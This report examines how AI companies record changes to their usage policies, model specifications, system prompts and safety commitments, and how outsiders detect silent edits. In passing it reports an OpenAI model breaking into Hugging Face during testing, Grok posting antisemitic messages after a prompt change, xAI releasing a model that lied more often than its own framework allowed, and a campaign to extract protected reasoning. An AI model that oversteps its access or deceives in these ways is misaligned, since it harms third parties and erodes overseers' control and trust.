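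Whether a use is allowed now depends on the harm it does rather than on its field of activity. The Intercept gives the example of a defence ministry using ChatGPT to help process procurement orders. On a plain reading, the old text prohibited this, because buying supplies for an army is a military use. The new text probably allows it, since processing an order neither injures anyone nor develops a weapon. The Independent's *OpenAI: ChatGPT company quietly softens ban on using AI for military* quotes OpenAI as telling users that they should have "flexibility" as long as they obeyed the law and harmed nobody.

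OpenAI's changelog entry reads: "We've updated our Usage Policies to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." OpenAI also posted a notice about the rewrite, in which The Intercept found the words "clearer" and "more readable". According to Mint's *OpenAI allows using its AI for ‘military and warfare’ purposes*, OpenAI later replaced "clearer" with "added service-specific guidance", and The Independent quoted the later version. Neither version of the notice mentions the ban on military and warfare uses.

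The Intercept and The Independent both called the change unannounced. Under the definitions used here, it was an incompletely logged change, because OpenAI dated the revision and posted an entry, though the distinction would have mattered little to anyone who relied on that entry. Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change mostly went unnoticed until The Intercept uncovered it on the Friday of that week.

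Three missing words are hard to spot when nearly every sentence on a page has moved, and even people who regularly compare policies could miss them. Open Terms Archive's *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (2024), a memo by an independent contributor, covers the same rewrite in some detail. It describes three new lists of prohibitions and the rules for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a purpose. On the general list, it reports only that OpenAI had incorporated the existing restrictions, rephrased them and added examples.

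OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that "Don't harm others" was broad yet easily grasped. He declined to say whether that principle covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

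OpenAI's fullest explanation of the change appears in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, updated on 14 January 2024. OpenAI said that it was already working with DARPA on securing open-source software, and that it "was not clear" whether its previous policies, which used the word "military", would have allowed such work. It said the policy update was meant "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

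This is a real reason, and it partly explains the word "clearer". The old example appeared under a heading about physical harm, so one could argue that it never banned harmless work for a defence agency. But if OpenAI itself was unsure, deleting the words settled the question in favour of the military customer, and readers needed to know that. Four days after the revision, OpenAI described the DARPA work as under way, so the work had probably started while the old text applied.

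The experts The Intercept consulted disagreed with OpenAI more about the merits of the change than about the facts. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the new text put legality ahead of safety, since much weapons development is lawful. Lucy Suchman, a professor emerita at Lancaster University, expected the narrower word "weapons" to leave room for supporting military operations in other ways. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, found the remaining language vague on enforcement. The Intercept noted that nothing OpenAI then offered could plausibly kill anyone directly. It had reported a year earlier that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the old ban, so the practical effect of deleting the ban is uncertain.

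An honest entry would have taken two sentences: "We removed 'military and warfare' from the examples of disallowed uses, and kept the ban on developing or using weapons. We did this because we want to take on some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools." OpenAI gave journalists this information within a week but never added it to the changelog, which still describes the updated policy as "clearer" almost three years later.

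It is also unclear when OpenAI introduced the ban. A third-party copy of the text that OpenAI issued on 15 February 2023 includes the heading about physical harm but no examples beneath it. The changelog has no entry between that date and January 2024. Either the copy omits the examples, or OpenAI added them later without logging the change, in which case the changelog records neither the ban's introduction nor its removal.

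Later changes to OpenAI's position on military work are just as hard to follow from the log. By October 2025 the policies prohibited national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval", but no log entry up to then mentions this rule. In 2026 OpenAI took over a Pentagon deal from Anthropic and, after protests from staff and users, added contract terms against the surveillance of Americans. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted the details on X. On 8 July OpenAI published principles for its national security work. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as barring the use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI did not change its usage policies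 at that point. The tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) compared copies from 29 June and 26 July and found that only the style of the apostrophes had changed.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI's revision of 21 October 2026, the best documented in the log, brought the national security principles into the usage policies. The entry lists five subjects and gives an effective date of 20 November, which gave customers 30 days to adapt. The policies do not promise a notice period, so OpenAI could allow less time for the next revision.

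OpenAI also put a "Previous Version" link beside the effective date at the top of the page. A separate help-centre article summarises the changes in four points and adds, unlike the changelog, that existing customer agreements and any permissions in them continue to apply.

Customers can sign up for notices of changes to the usage policies through OpenAI's form, *Subscribe to receive policy update notifications*, instead of having to remember to check the page. The form requires a name, an e-mail address and a company name, and the notices cover only the usage policies. OpenAI links to it at the end of a paragraph inside the policies, so mostly people who are already reading them will find it.

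The entry uses "clarify" or "clarified" for three of its subjects: the use of OpenAI's outputs to train other models, the protection of children and teenagers, and high-stakes uses. The October 2025 text is available, so readers can check how accurate the word is.

OpenAI now bars customers from using its models to make training data, write training tasks or give scores and corrections for a model intended as a substitute for its own. It also forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the hidden record of how a model works through a task. The help-centre article calls the training restrictions "existing", but the October 2025 usage policies had no section on them. They can only have existed in OpenAI's other terms, so customers who read only the usage policies would not have seen them before.

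OpenAI's policy explains these rules by saying that a model trained on its outputs can acquire their capabilities without the accompanying safeguards. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that a coordinated campaign to extract protected reasoning sped up the rule change. OpenAI had disclosed the campaign on 30 September. It peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 accounts. The changelog doesn't mention the campaign.

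OpenAI has broadened its rule on high-stakes uses. In 2025 it prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review in areas such as housing, insurance and credit. It now prohibits automating "high-stakes actions", including transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights or access to services. In 2025, the developer of a program that files tenants' applications for housing benefit with no human check could have argued that filing a form is not a decision. That argument no longer works. The changelog identifies the subject of the change, but readers can't tell from the word "clarified" that the rule became broader.

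The word is more accurate for the rules on children and teenagers. OpenAI split one list into two, one on sexual abuse and one on teenagers' use of its products, and added items such as sextortion. The earlier text already banned exploiting or endangering anyone under 18, so the new items mostly spell out what that ban covered.

Neither the entry nor the help-centre summary clearly mentions two other changes. The 2025 text prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. The 2026 text prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others, which moves the focus from the advice to the suppliers of the tools. It also prohibits implying that the AI itself holds professional credentials. OpenAI may count these changes under "requirements for high-stakes uses", but a lawyer who read the 2025 rule closely would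 want them listed.

The more important omission is a new section in which OpenAI says it may grant particular partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions, giving national security as an example. The changelog mentions approval requirements for national security and law enforcement, which sound like extra restrictions, but not a general power to waive rules. Such a power may well be sensible, and OpenAI lists the factors it will consider, including safeguards and a partner's commitments. But OpenAI doesn't commit in the usage policies to publishing the exceptions, so a reader can't be sure that a given rule applies to everyone.

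The national security rules now depend partly on a linked statement of principles, so a complete record would also have to cover revisions to that statement.

### Dates and old copies

OpenAI dates some changelog entries by when the text changed or was published, and others by when it took effect. The 2023 entry's date matches the page's heading at the time, "Updated Feb 15th, 2023". The January 2024 date is the day the text changed. The October 2025 date is the effective date, as the copy printed on 3 October showed. In 2026 OpenAI went back to using the publication date and gave the effective date in words.

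This could matter in a dispute. Suppose OpenAI suspends one account for conduct on 10 October 2025 and another for conduct on 1 November 2026. The old rules governed both, but someone relying only on the entry dates would get the 2025 case right and wrongly apply the new rules to the 2026 case, because the 2026 entry is dated 21 October. OpenAI could prevent this by giving every entry a publication date and an effective date.

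The effective date at the top of the page does not always identify a single version of the text either. On 3 October 2025 the policies read "We hold people accountable for appropriate use of our services". By 7 November, OpenAI had corrected "appropriate" to "inappropriate" without changing the effective date or adding a changelog entry. The slip could not have misled anyone, but the correction shows that OpenAI changes the page without logging it when it considers the change trivial. Outsiders can judge whether a change was trivial only if they have copies of both versions.

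OpenAI makes few earlier versions available. The November 2026 page links only to the version immediately before it, which leaves 12 of the 14 logged texts without a link. That link may be temporary. In October 2025 OpenAI linked to the previous version in a banner, at an address containing the revision number 1, but the banner had gone by 7 November, after the new text took effect. The 2026 link is part of the page's heading, so it may last longer, but this is unconfirmed, as is whether the 2025 address still works.

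The October 2025 banner also linked to a help-centre article explaining that year's changes. OpenAI has since reused the address for its 2026 summary, so the old link now leads to a description of a different revision.

OpenAI preserves its old contracts more carefully than its old usage policies. Its *Business Terms* (2023) from August of that year are still online at their own address. They incorporate by reference the usage policies, which then included the ban on military uses. A business customer can therefore retrieve the contract it accepted in August 2023, but the current policy page has no link to the usage rules that were part of it.

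### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

The table covers the same five questions for other developers' usage policies and includes OpenAI's latest revision for comparison. "Unconfirmed" again means the item may exist.

| Policy | What changed? | When? | Why? | Earlier wording? | How would a reader learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Five subjects listed; at least one change missing | Publication and effective dates | General reason for the training rules | Previous version linked | 30 days' notice, help-centre article, sign-up form |
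| Anthropic, September 2025 | Summary by subject | Effective date | General reasons | Unconfirmed | Announcement before the effective date |
| Google, March 2023 | Unconfirmed | "Last modified" date | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Meta and xAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Anthropic announced its revision before it took effect on 15 September 2025. C# Corner's *Usage Policy Update* (2025), a version of the announcement on a site for programmers, attributes the changes to user feedback, product development and new regulations. According to this version, Anthropic added detail on which cybersecurity uses it prohibits because Claude had become able to operate computers and write software with less supervision. That is a better explanation than OpenAI gave for its revision the following month, but readers still need the old text to know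 whether the added detail prohibited anything new.

Anthropic has since issued another version, effective 12 November 2026. It is unconfirmed how the company described the changes or whether it keeps earlier usage policies online, as it does with earlier versions of the RSP.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) is marked "Last modified: 14 March 2023", and a copy saved in November 2024 still had that date. If the date is reliable, Google did not change the policy for 20 months, during which OpenAI rewrote its own. But a company can edit a policy without updating the date, and the date alone would not show a correction like OpenAI's to the word "inappropriate".

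## Model specifications published as dated versions on GitHub

OpenAI keeps a much fuller record of its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave, than of its usage policies. Since February 2025, it has kept the source text in a public GitHub repository, which preserves the history of changes. The repository also archives the released web pages, and each release has its own page with the date in its URL.

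### Where the versions are

OpenAI set up this arrangement with the second release of its Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (12 February 2025), it committed to publishing new versions regularly in the repository. It also dedicated the text to the public domain under a Creative Commons CC0 licence, which lets anyone copy and republish it without permission. This helps preserve the record, since a library, a journalist or a rival can legally keep a complete public copy.

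The dedication covered "this new version", not the one before. Mezha (2024), a Ukrainian technology site, reported on 9 May 2024 that OpenAI had shared a first draft and would post news of changes over the following year. OpenAI put that draft on its own server at an address containing the date 8 May 2024, but it is unconfirmed whether the draft is still online. The GitHub archive starts with the second release, so its history can't show the rewrite between May 2024 and February 2025, which OpenAI called a major update. Readers had to rely on their own comparisons or on those of people like the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who warned in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that he was going into more detail than most readers needed.

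In the February post, OpenAI also told readers not to expect a blog post about every update and directed them to the Model Spec's own site. Most later releases have still had a post, as well as an entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a help-centre page that also covers new and retired models.

| Release | OpenAI's main points, shortened | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | First draft | Yes |
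| 12 February 2025 | More customisation and intellectual freedom; public-domain dedication | Yes |
| 11 April 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 12 September 2025 | Top level of authority renamed and raised; principles for models that take actions | None linked in the notes |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; new section on users' ties to other people | Yes |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Yes |
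| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on teenagers and false premises; section on capabilities and limits | One on teenagers, linked in the notes |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganised around five values; most style guidance retired | Yes |

Dated addresses let researchers cite the exact text they tested a model against, which OpenAI's usage-policy page doesn't. The October release of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, has its own page with "October 27, 2025" at the top. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the latest release, links to the page for 29 October 2026. That link should still lead to the right text after the next revision, unlike the link to the Preparedness Framework in the September post on Astra.

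The release notes are less dependable. Their entries for the 2025 releases and for August 2026 link to the main address, where OpenAI always puts the latest text, so the link in the December 2025 entry leads to a later version. The notes also have no public revision history. In Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party feed that copies the entries, the August entry refers to "our blog post", while a copy of OpenAI's page has "our ChatGPT for Teens blog post". The page doesn't show whether OpenAI or the copyist changed the wording.

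It is also unclear when OpenAI posted the October 2026 entry. Releasebot first recorded it on 6 November, although it had picked up another entry, dated 30 October, four days earlier. Releasebot may have missed the October 2026 entry at first, or OpenAI may have added it about a week late and dated it to the day of the release. If OpenAI added it late, people who followed only the notes got no notice on the day of the release.

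### What Git adds

GitHub is built on Git, a program that records the history of a set of files. The unit of that history is the commit, which is one recorded change. Suppose somebody at OpenAI edits the Model Spec and commits the result. Git then does the following:

1. It takes a snapshot of every file and computes an identifier for the snapshot with a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. If one comma changes, the string comes out completely different.
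2. It writes a small record containing the snapshot's identifier, the identifier of the previous commit, the names of the people who wrote and committed the change, two dates and a message.
3. It hashes that record too, and the result is the identifier of the new commit.

Because every record includes the identifier of the commit before it, an identifier depends on the entire history up to that point. In symbols, if H is the hash function, Sₙ the nth snapshot and Mₙ the names, dates and message, then

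IDₙ = H(Sₙ, IDₙ₋₁, Mₙ).

Git computes each commit identifier from the text, so a developer cannot reuse one for a different text by mistake, as they could a version label. If someone alters the first version, its identifier changes, and so does the identifier of every later commit, because each identifier depends on the one before it.

Git stores full snapshots, so it can compare any two of them. It looks for the longest sequence of lines that the two texts share in the same order, and marks the rest as deleted or added. A reader who last opened the Model Spec in September 2025 can compare that release directly with the one from August 2026 and skip the two in between. Anthropic's redlines only compare each version with the one before it.

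Git compares versions of a file line by line. If each paragraph is a single long line, changing one word makes Git show the old paragraph as deleted and the new one as added, though GitHub also highlights the words that differ. A moved paragraph appears as a deletion in one place and an addition in another, and the reader has to notice that they match.

### What the owner of a repository can still do

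Git was designed to help programmers work together, not to hold organisations to their commitments. A repository's owner can replace old commits with new ones and overwrite the published history, which is called a force push. GitHub lets owners block force pushes, but they can also lift the block or delete the repository.

Commit dates are weak evidence of when a specification was published. Git takes a commit's author and committer dates from the computer of the person who makes it, and that person can set both to anything with a simple command. Changing a date later would change the commit's hash, but the hash doesn't show that the original date was accurate. GitHub's log of when it received each push is better evidence because the developer doesn't write it, though it is available only as long as GitHub keeps it.

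Other people's copies are what make a rewritten history detectable. A toy version of the scheme shows why. Let the identifier of a version be the number of letters in its text plus seven times the previous identifier, keeping only the last three digits. An invented developer publishes three versions of a policy:

- Version 1: "We test every model before release." (29 letters)
- Version 2: "We test every major model before release. We publish the results." (53 letters)
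- Version 3: the same, plus "We review this policy yearly." (77 letters)

The identifiers are 29, then 53 + 7 × 29 = 256, then 77 + 7 × 256 = 1,869, which shortens to 869. Later the developer wants to hide that it ever promised to test every model, so it inserts "major" into version 1 and republishes the history.

| Version | Identifier in the original | Identifier after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
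| 1 | 29 | 34 |
| 2 | 256 | 291 |
| 3 | 869 | 114 |

Versions 2 and 3 have the same words as before, but their identifiers are different. A customer who wrote down "869" in a contract file can now tell that something in the past has changed, without having saved any of the text. A customer who copied the whole repository can also read the original version 1. In real Git, that customer wouldn't need to be suspicious, because Git would report that the developer had forced a change the next time they updated their copy.

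The toy identifier is easy to match with a different word, since every five-letter word gives the same number as "major". Git's identifiers are normally 40 characters long, and a developer tinkering with the wording would have almost no chance of producing a different text with the same one.

If nobody had copied the repository or noted a commit identifier before the developer rewrote its history, the new history would look sound. If only one person had a copy, the developer could accuse that person of forging it, because anyone can build a consistent chain of commits with false names and dates. Several matching independent copies would make the accusation hard to believe. Commits signed with the developer's private key would disprove it, because nobody else could have produced the signatures. The Model Spec is in the public domain, which makes independent copies more likely, but the number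 of people who keep one up to date is unconfirmed.

### The notes compared with the text

OpenAI publishes only finished releases on GitHub, in effect one commit for each. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes an internal process in which any employee can propose or comment on a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Dozens of people have contributed wording. The public history includes none of their proposals or objections, so readers depend on what OpenAI chooses to write elsewhere to learn the reasons for a change.

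OpenAI sometimes explains its changes to the Model Spec. Its notes for 18 August 2026 list the removal of outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The March post had already given an example of such guidance. The Model Spec once advised models to show their working before stating the answer to a hard calculation, and newer models learn to do this in training. That advice may well be part of what OpenAI removed in August. The explanation is good, but readers have to find it in a separate document from five months earlier.

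The August entry ends with "a few other small changes and copy edits". The phrase separates small changes from copy edits, so at least some of the unnamed edits presumably did more than fix the prose, though what they were is unconfirmed. The entries for October and December 2025 end with similar lines about minor edits and clarifications. Because the dated versions are on GitHub, anyone can compare the December and August texts to check that these edits were small, whereas with an ordinary web page a customer would have to take OpenAI's word for it.

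Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked from a full comparison of the 29 October 2026 release with the previous text, so his findings can be compared with OpenAI's own accounts. His most interesting finding concerns the section on controlling side effects, such as files that a model deletes while doing another task.

Every section of the Model Spec has one of five levels of authority, which from strongest to weakest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in conversation, but a user or developer can explicitly switch off a user-level rule. The level appears as a single word under the section's heading. In the notes, as copied by Releasebot, OpenAI reported that it had revised its guidance on side effects. In the changelog on GitHub, it added that the section was now a user-level principle, but only the old text shows that the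 section used to be at root level.

Without that text, a reader can't tell from the changelog entry whether OpenAI strengthened or weakened the rule, since a rule can reach the user level by moving up from guideline or down from any of the other three levels. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), which summarised the changelog for a general audience, gave the new level but not the old one. The change is material by Zhu's standard, because it alters the strength of an obligation, and OpenAI only partly announced it.

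The practical effect of the demotion is less clear. Suppose a user asks a model to clear space on a shared drive and not to bother reporting what it deletes. The request can cancel the duty to report only if that duty is a user-level rule. But a root rule may allow users to accept side effects, and Mowshowitz, who was sorry to see the demotion, relays the assessment of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that users could already do so before the change. The new text also has a root-level rule that the model must treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. That rule is sensible, given that an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing a few months earlier. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) placed the whole update against the background of that incident.

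Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had removed two user-level sections, "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and described this as retiring style guidance. OpenAI had some grounds for the description, because in February 2025 it had presented warmth and empathy as part of the model's conversational style. But its March 2026 post gave tone and style as examples of guideline-level defaults, and truthfulness and objectivity as examples of user-level ones. By that account, the two sections were more serious than style guidance. OpenAI's October post has a part on new and retired sections, but it is unconfirmed whether it names these two.

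He also noticed that OpenAI's overview now puts more emphasis on privacy and lawbreaking, and less on physical harm, when it explains what root rules are for. The October 2025 text, which is still available for comparison, already listed breaking the law beside catastrophic risk, physical harm and undermining the order of authority, so only the emphasis on privacy is new in that passage.

Such changes took some work to find because OpenAI had also renamed the model throughout, from "the assistant" to "GPT". A line-by-line comparison therefore marks every paragraph that mentions the model, and a one-word change of authority level is easy to miss among them. Programmers deal with this by putting a mechanical renaming in one commit and the real edits in another. OpenAI could do the same with almost no effort, and readers could then skip the renaming.

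In the March post, OpenAI argued that published rules constrain change "by requiring any change to be explicit". This is true of the wording, since others can find any difference in the public text, but the side-effects entry shows that the meaning of a change isn't always explicit. The repository also covers only what OpenAI publishes. According to the October 2025 text, system-level instructions can also come from "detailed policies" or from a message that OpenAI inserts into the conversation, and the public version of the Model Spec may leave out details. A change to any of this unpublished material would not appear in the commits.

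### Anthropic's constitution and published system prompts

Anthropic first published its constitution for Claude, a model specification, in May 2023 as a list of principles in a web post. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a much longer document, released into the public domain under CC0. A redline between the two would be of little use, as with version 3.0 of the RSP. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has revised the constitution since January, or whether it keeps dated copies as it does for the RSP.

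Small revisions to the constitution would also be harder to interpret than revisions to the Model Spec. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules in the Model Spec have levels of authority, so a reader can see at once that a rule has moved from root to user. If Anthropic rewrote a paragraph about what honesty means to Claude, careful readers could compare both versions and still disagree about whether the new one is more or less demanding. That is a reason to publish an explanation with each revision, in addition to the old text.

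A system prompt is the instructions that a company places before a conversation, usually hidden from the user. Changing it can alter a model's behaviour overnight without new training, so its history is at least as interesting as a specification's. OpenAI announced in its release notes on 22 January 2026 that it had updated the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality. The note describes the intended effect, a more conversational tone that adapts better to context, but doesn't include the prompt's old or new wording.

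Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, on a documentation page with entries for each model and date. It keeps old entries when it adds new ones, so readers can compare versions, but they have to copy the texts into a comparison tool. In 2025 the published prompts left out the instructions for tools such as web search. It is unconfirmed whether they still omit them.

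xAI chose GitHub. It began to publish the prompts for its chatbot Grok there in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised modification had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and outsiders could see in the repository that xAI had deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. They had the exact wording, which no press statement would necessarily have given them. But xAI's own explanation blamed outdated code elsewhere in the system, which wasn't part of the published prompts. The repository holds a copy of the instructions that xAI has chosen to release, and Git can prove that the copy hasn't changed since someone downloaded it. It can't prove that Grok was running on the same text.

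## Policy pages that keep no earlier versions

Updating an ordinary web page overwrites the old text unless the developer saves a copy, whereas a GitHub repository keeps old versions unless somebody removes them.

### What an overwritten page loses

When a developer edits a page on its website, the address stays the same and everyone who opens it gets the new text. If the page has a "last updated" date, the new date replaces the old one. Links to the page in contracts and news articles still work, but the page may no longer contain the words someone quoted from it.

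Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which reports on how the company is meeting its voluntary commitments, has been through several such edits. A copy on Anthropic's own server is dated 28 August 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic's Transparency Hub*, a third-party copy saved in March 2026, is dated 29 January 2026. The current page is dated 23 July 2026 and does not list what changed on any of these dates.

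At least one of the changes narrowed a statement about safeguards. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that external evaluations of its models use "zero data retention" settings, which stop the company from storing the content. In the July 2026 text, Anthropic uses those settings "when eligible". The new wording may be more accurate, but it allows for evaluations without the protection. Someone reading only the current page couldn't know that the statement used to be unconditional.

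Developers tend to use pages that keep no earlier versions for lists of voluntary commitments, statements of principle, mission statements and general overviews of safety work. Google, for example, has an overview of its four-phase process for responsible AI development, and its page of AI principles opens with the company's founding mission. These texts can contain firm promises, but customers don't have to accept them before using a product, so a company's lawyers have less reason to track versions than they do with a contract.

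### Google's AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees objected to one of its contracts. In that post, which is still online, Google described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It listed seven objectives and, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", four kinds of technology it would not design or deploy, including weapons and some forms of surveillance.

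Google announced a revision of its AI principles on 4 February 2025 in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. The post was mainly about Google's annual responsibility report, and it covered the principles after the report and an update to the Frontier Safety Framework. Google said the updated principles would focus on three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

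The post's reasons were that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and the G7 had published common frameworks, and that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. It also called for companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". It did not mention the list of applications that Google would not pursue, or use the words "weapons" or "surveillance".

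Google's *Our AI Principles* contains the revised text with no date, changelog or earlier wording. Someone reading it for the first time would not learn from it that Google had once ruled out building weapons.

Journalists found the change the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) relied on screenshots of the old page. The Washington Post used a copy in the Internet Archive. TheWrap's *Google Removes Promise Not to Pursue AI Applications for Weapons and Surveillance* reports that this copy still contained the list on 30 January. The archived copy let the press date the edit to within about five days, which was not possible from Google's page. TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* reports that Google answered questions about the removal by pointing to the blog post.

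Because the 2018 post survives, readers can compare the pledges with the new principles.

| What Google said in 2018 it would not design or deploy | Closest wording on the current page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm; where the risk is material, Google would proceed only if the benefits substantially outweighed it | Google develops applications whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks | The comparison of benefits and risks remains |
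| Weapons, and other technologies mainly intended to injure people | None | Dropped |
| Surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms | None | Dropped |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes principles of international law and human rights | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" those principles | A ban became an aim |

Google also removed promises from the page that attracted less attention than the weapons pledge. In 2018 it promised to design systems that gave people appropriate opportunities for "feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". The current page mentions feedback but not explanations or appeal. The old text also promised an opportunity for notice and consent in the use of data, while the new one refers only to "promoting privacy and security". Google may make similar promises in other documents, but it did not tell readers of this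 page that it had removed them.

Google announced a revision and described the new text, so this was an incompletely logged change rather than a silent edit. A reader who remembered the 2018 list could have guessed from the passage on national security which way the policy was moving, but a reader who has to remember the old rule to understand the announcement has not really been told that it changed. Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance* also criticised the post for noting the update without specifying the changes.

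US senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch complained about this in a letter that Senator Markey's office (2025) published on 19 February. They pointed out that the blog post did not mention the removal, and asked Google to explain by 7 March why it had dropped the limits on weapons and surveillance. Whether Google replied is unconfirmed. In its next annual report, Google (2026) still described the revision only as reflecting its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

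The 2018 post partly serves as an archived prior version. One line added at the top tells readers that Google has updated the principles and where to find the latest. The note doesn't identify which pledges have lapsed, and the principles page doesn't direct readers to the post. It is unconfirmed whether the list on the principles page changed between 2018 and January 2025.

Even the current text is hard to identify. Google publishes its principles both on a web page and in a PDF, *AI Principles*. The PDF's introduction says the company hopes to help others "build their own solutions", while the web page describes these as "bold and responsible solutions". The difference is unimportant, but neither text has a date or version label, so readers can't tell which is newer.

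### Anthropic and the White House commitments

In July 2023 Anthropic and other leading AI companies agreed to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which included pledges to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias. Around the end of February 2025, Anthropic removed these commitments from its Transparency Hub. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, noticed the removal. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the company appeared to have given no notice, and that separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse remained on the page. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour the removed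 commitments. By 28 August 2025 they were back on the page, fourth in a list of eight.

If Clark's statement is right, Anthropic changed its public list without changing its policy. That is better than abandoning the commitments, but readers of the page could not have known it. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023), companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The change of president did not end them, though a reader who saw them disappear from the page a few weeks later might reasonably have thought it had.

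The two cases give these answers to the five questions:

| Question | Google, February 2025 | Anthropic, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Google described the new tenets but not the dropped pledges | The Midas Project identified the removal |
| When? | Blog post dated 4 February; no date on the page | Known to within about a week, from The Midas Project |
| Why? | General reasons for the revision, none for dropping the pledges | Unconfirmed |
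| Earlier wording? | In the 2018 post and the Internet Archive | The commitments are in the government's archive of the Biden White House website |
| How would a reader have learned of it? | From the post that the principles had changed; from the press that the pledges had gone | From The Midas Project or the press |

Anthropic's record has improved since then. The foot of its Transparency Hub now offers an archived copy for each half-year since January 2025, which would let a reader find the change to the data-retention sentence, for example. But half-yearly copies can miss changes. If Anthropic removed and restored the White House commitments between January and June 2025, the single file for that period may not show it. The link in the January to June 2026 entry is also labelled "July to December 2025", like the link above it, and which file it opens is unconfirmed.

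### Outsiders who keep the record

Open Terms Archive runs a collection for generative AI, using software that stores a new version whenever a document's wording changes. It says the collection covers 12 services and 56 documents, which a server in Bremen checks twice a day. The Platform Governance Archive, a research project at the University of Bremen, reuses the data to study platforms' policies over the long term. The collection began on 11 November 2025, nine months after Google's revision, which was too late to record either case above.

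The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard records changes to developers' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes some of the group's findings. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Software that compares versions of a policy would not have detected this apparent breach, because xAI had not changed the text.

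Watchtower's entries are also arguments, and readers should treat them that way. Gallagher describes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to satisfy California's SB 53, as significantly thinner than the RSP and part of an effort to minimise its legal obligations. Anthropic says the compliance framework covers what regulators require, while the RSP sets out what the company believes best practice should be. Readers need both documents to judge between these accounts, and an archive can provide both texts without taking a side.

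Commercial trackers sell alerts to lawyers and compliance staff. ConductAtlas, for example, e-mails customers when a company changes its terms and publishes a short record of each change, with the timestamps of the copies it compared. Only subscribers can read its full analysis. Anyone can cite the public records, but they depend on ConductAtlas's subscription business and may be no more permanent than the pages they track.

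### What the trackers miss

A tracker covers only the addresses on its list, and only from the day it starts. Fifty-six documents across 12 services is fewer than five per service, which is unlikely to include every page on which a developer makes a safety promise. A tracker can also miss a promise that moves to a new document, or a sentence that a developer posts and withdraws between two checks. The Open Terms Archive collection is limited to English texts for the European Union, so it can miss wording that a developer shows only to Americans. Fetching also sometimes fails, and one way to help with the collection is to "restore failing terms". Most importantly, comparing versions can show that a sentence was removed, but not why, or whether the company still considers itself bound by it.

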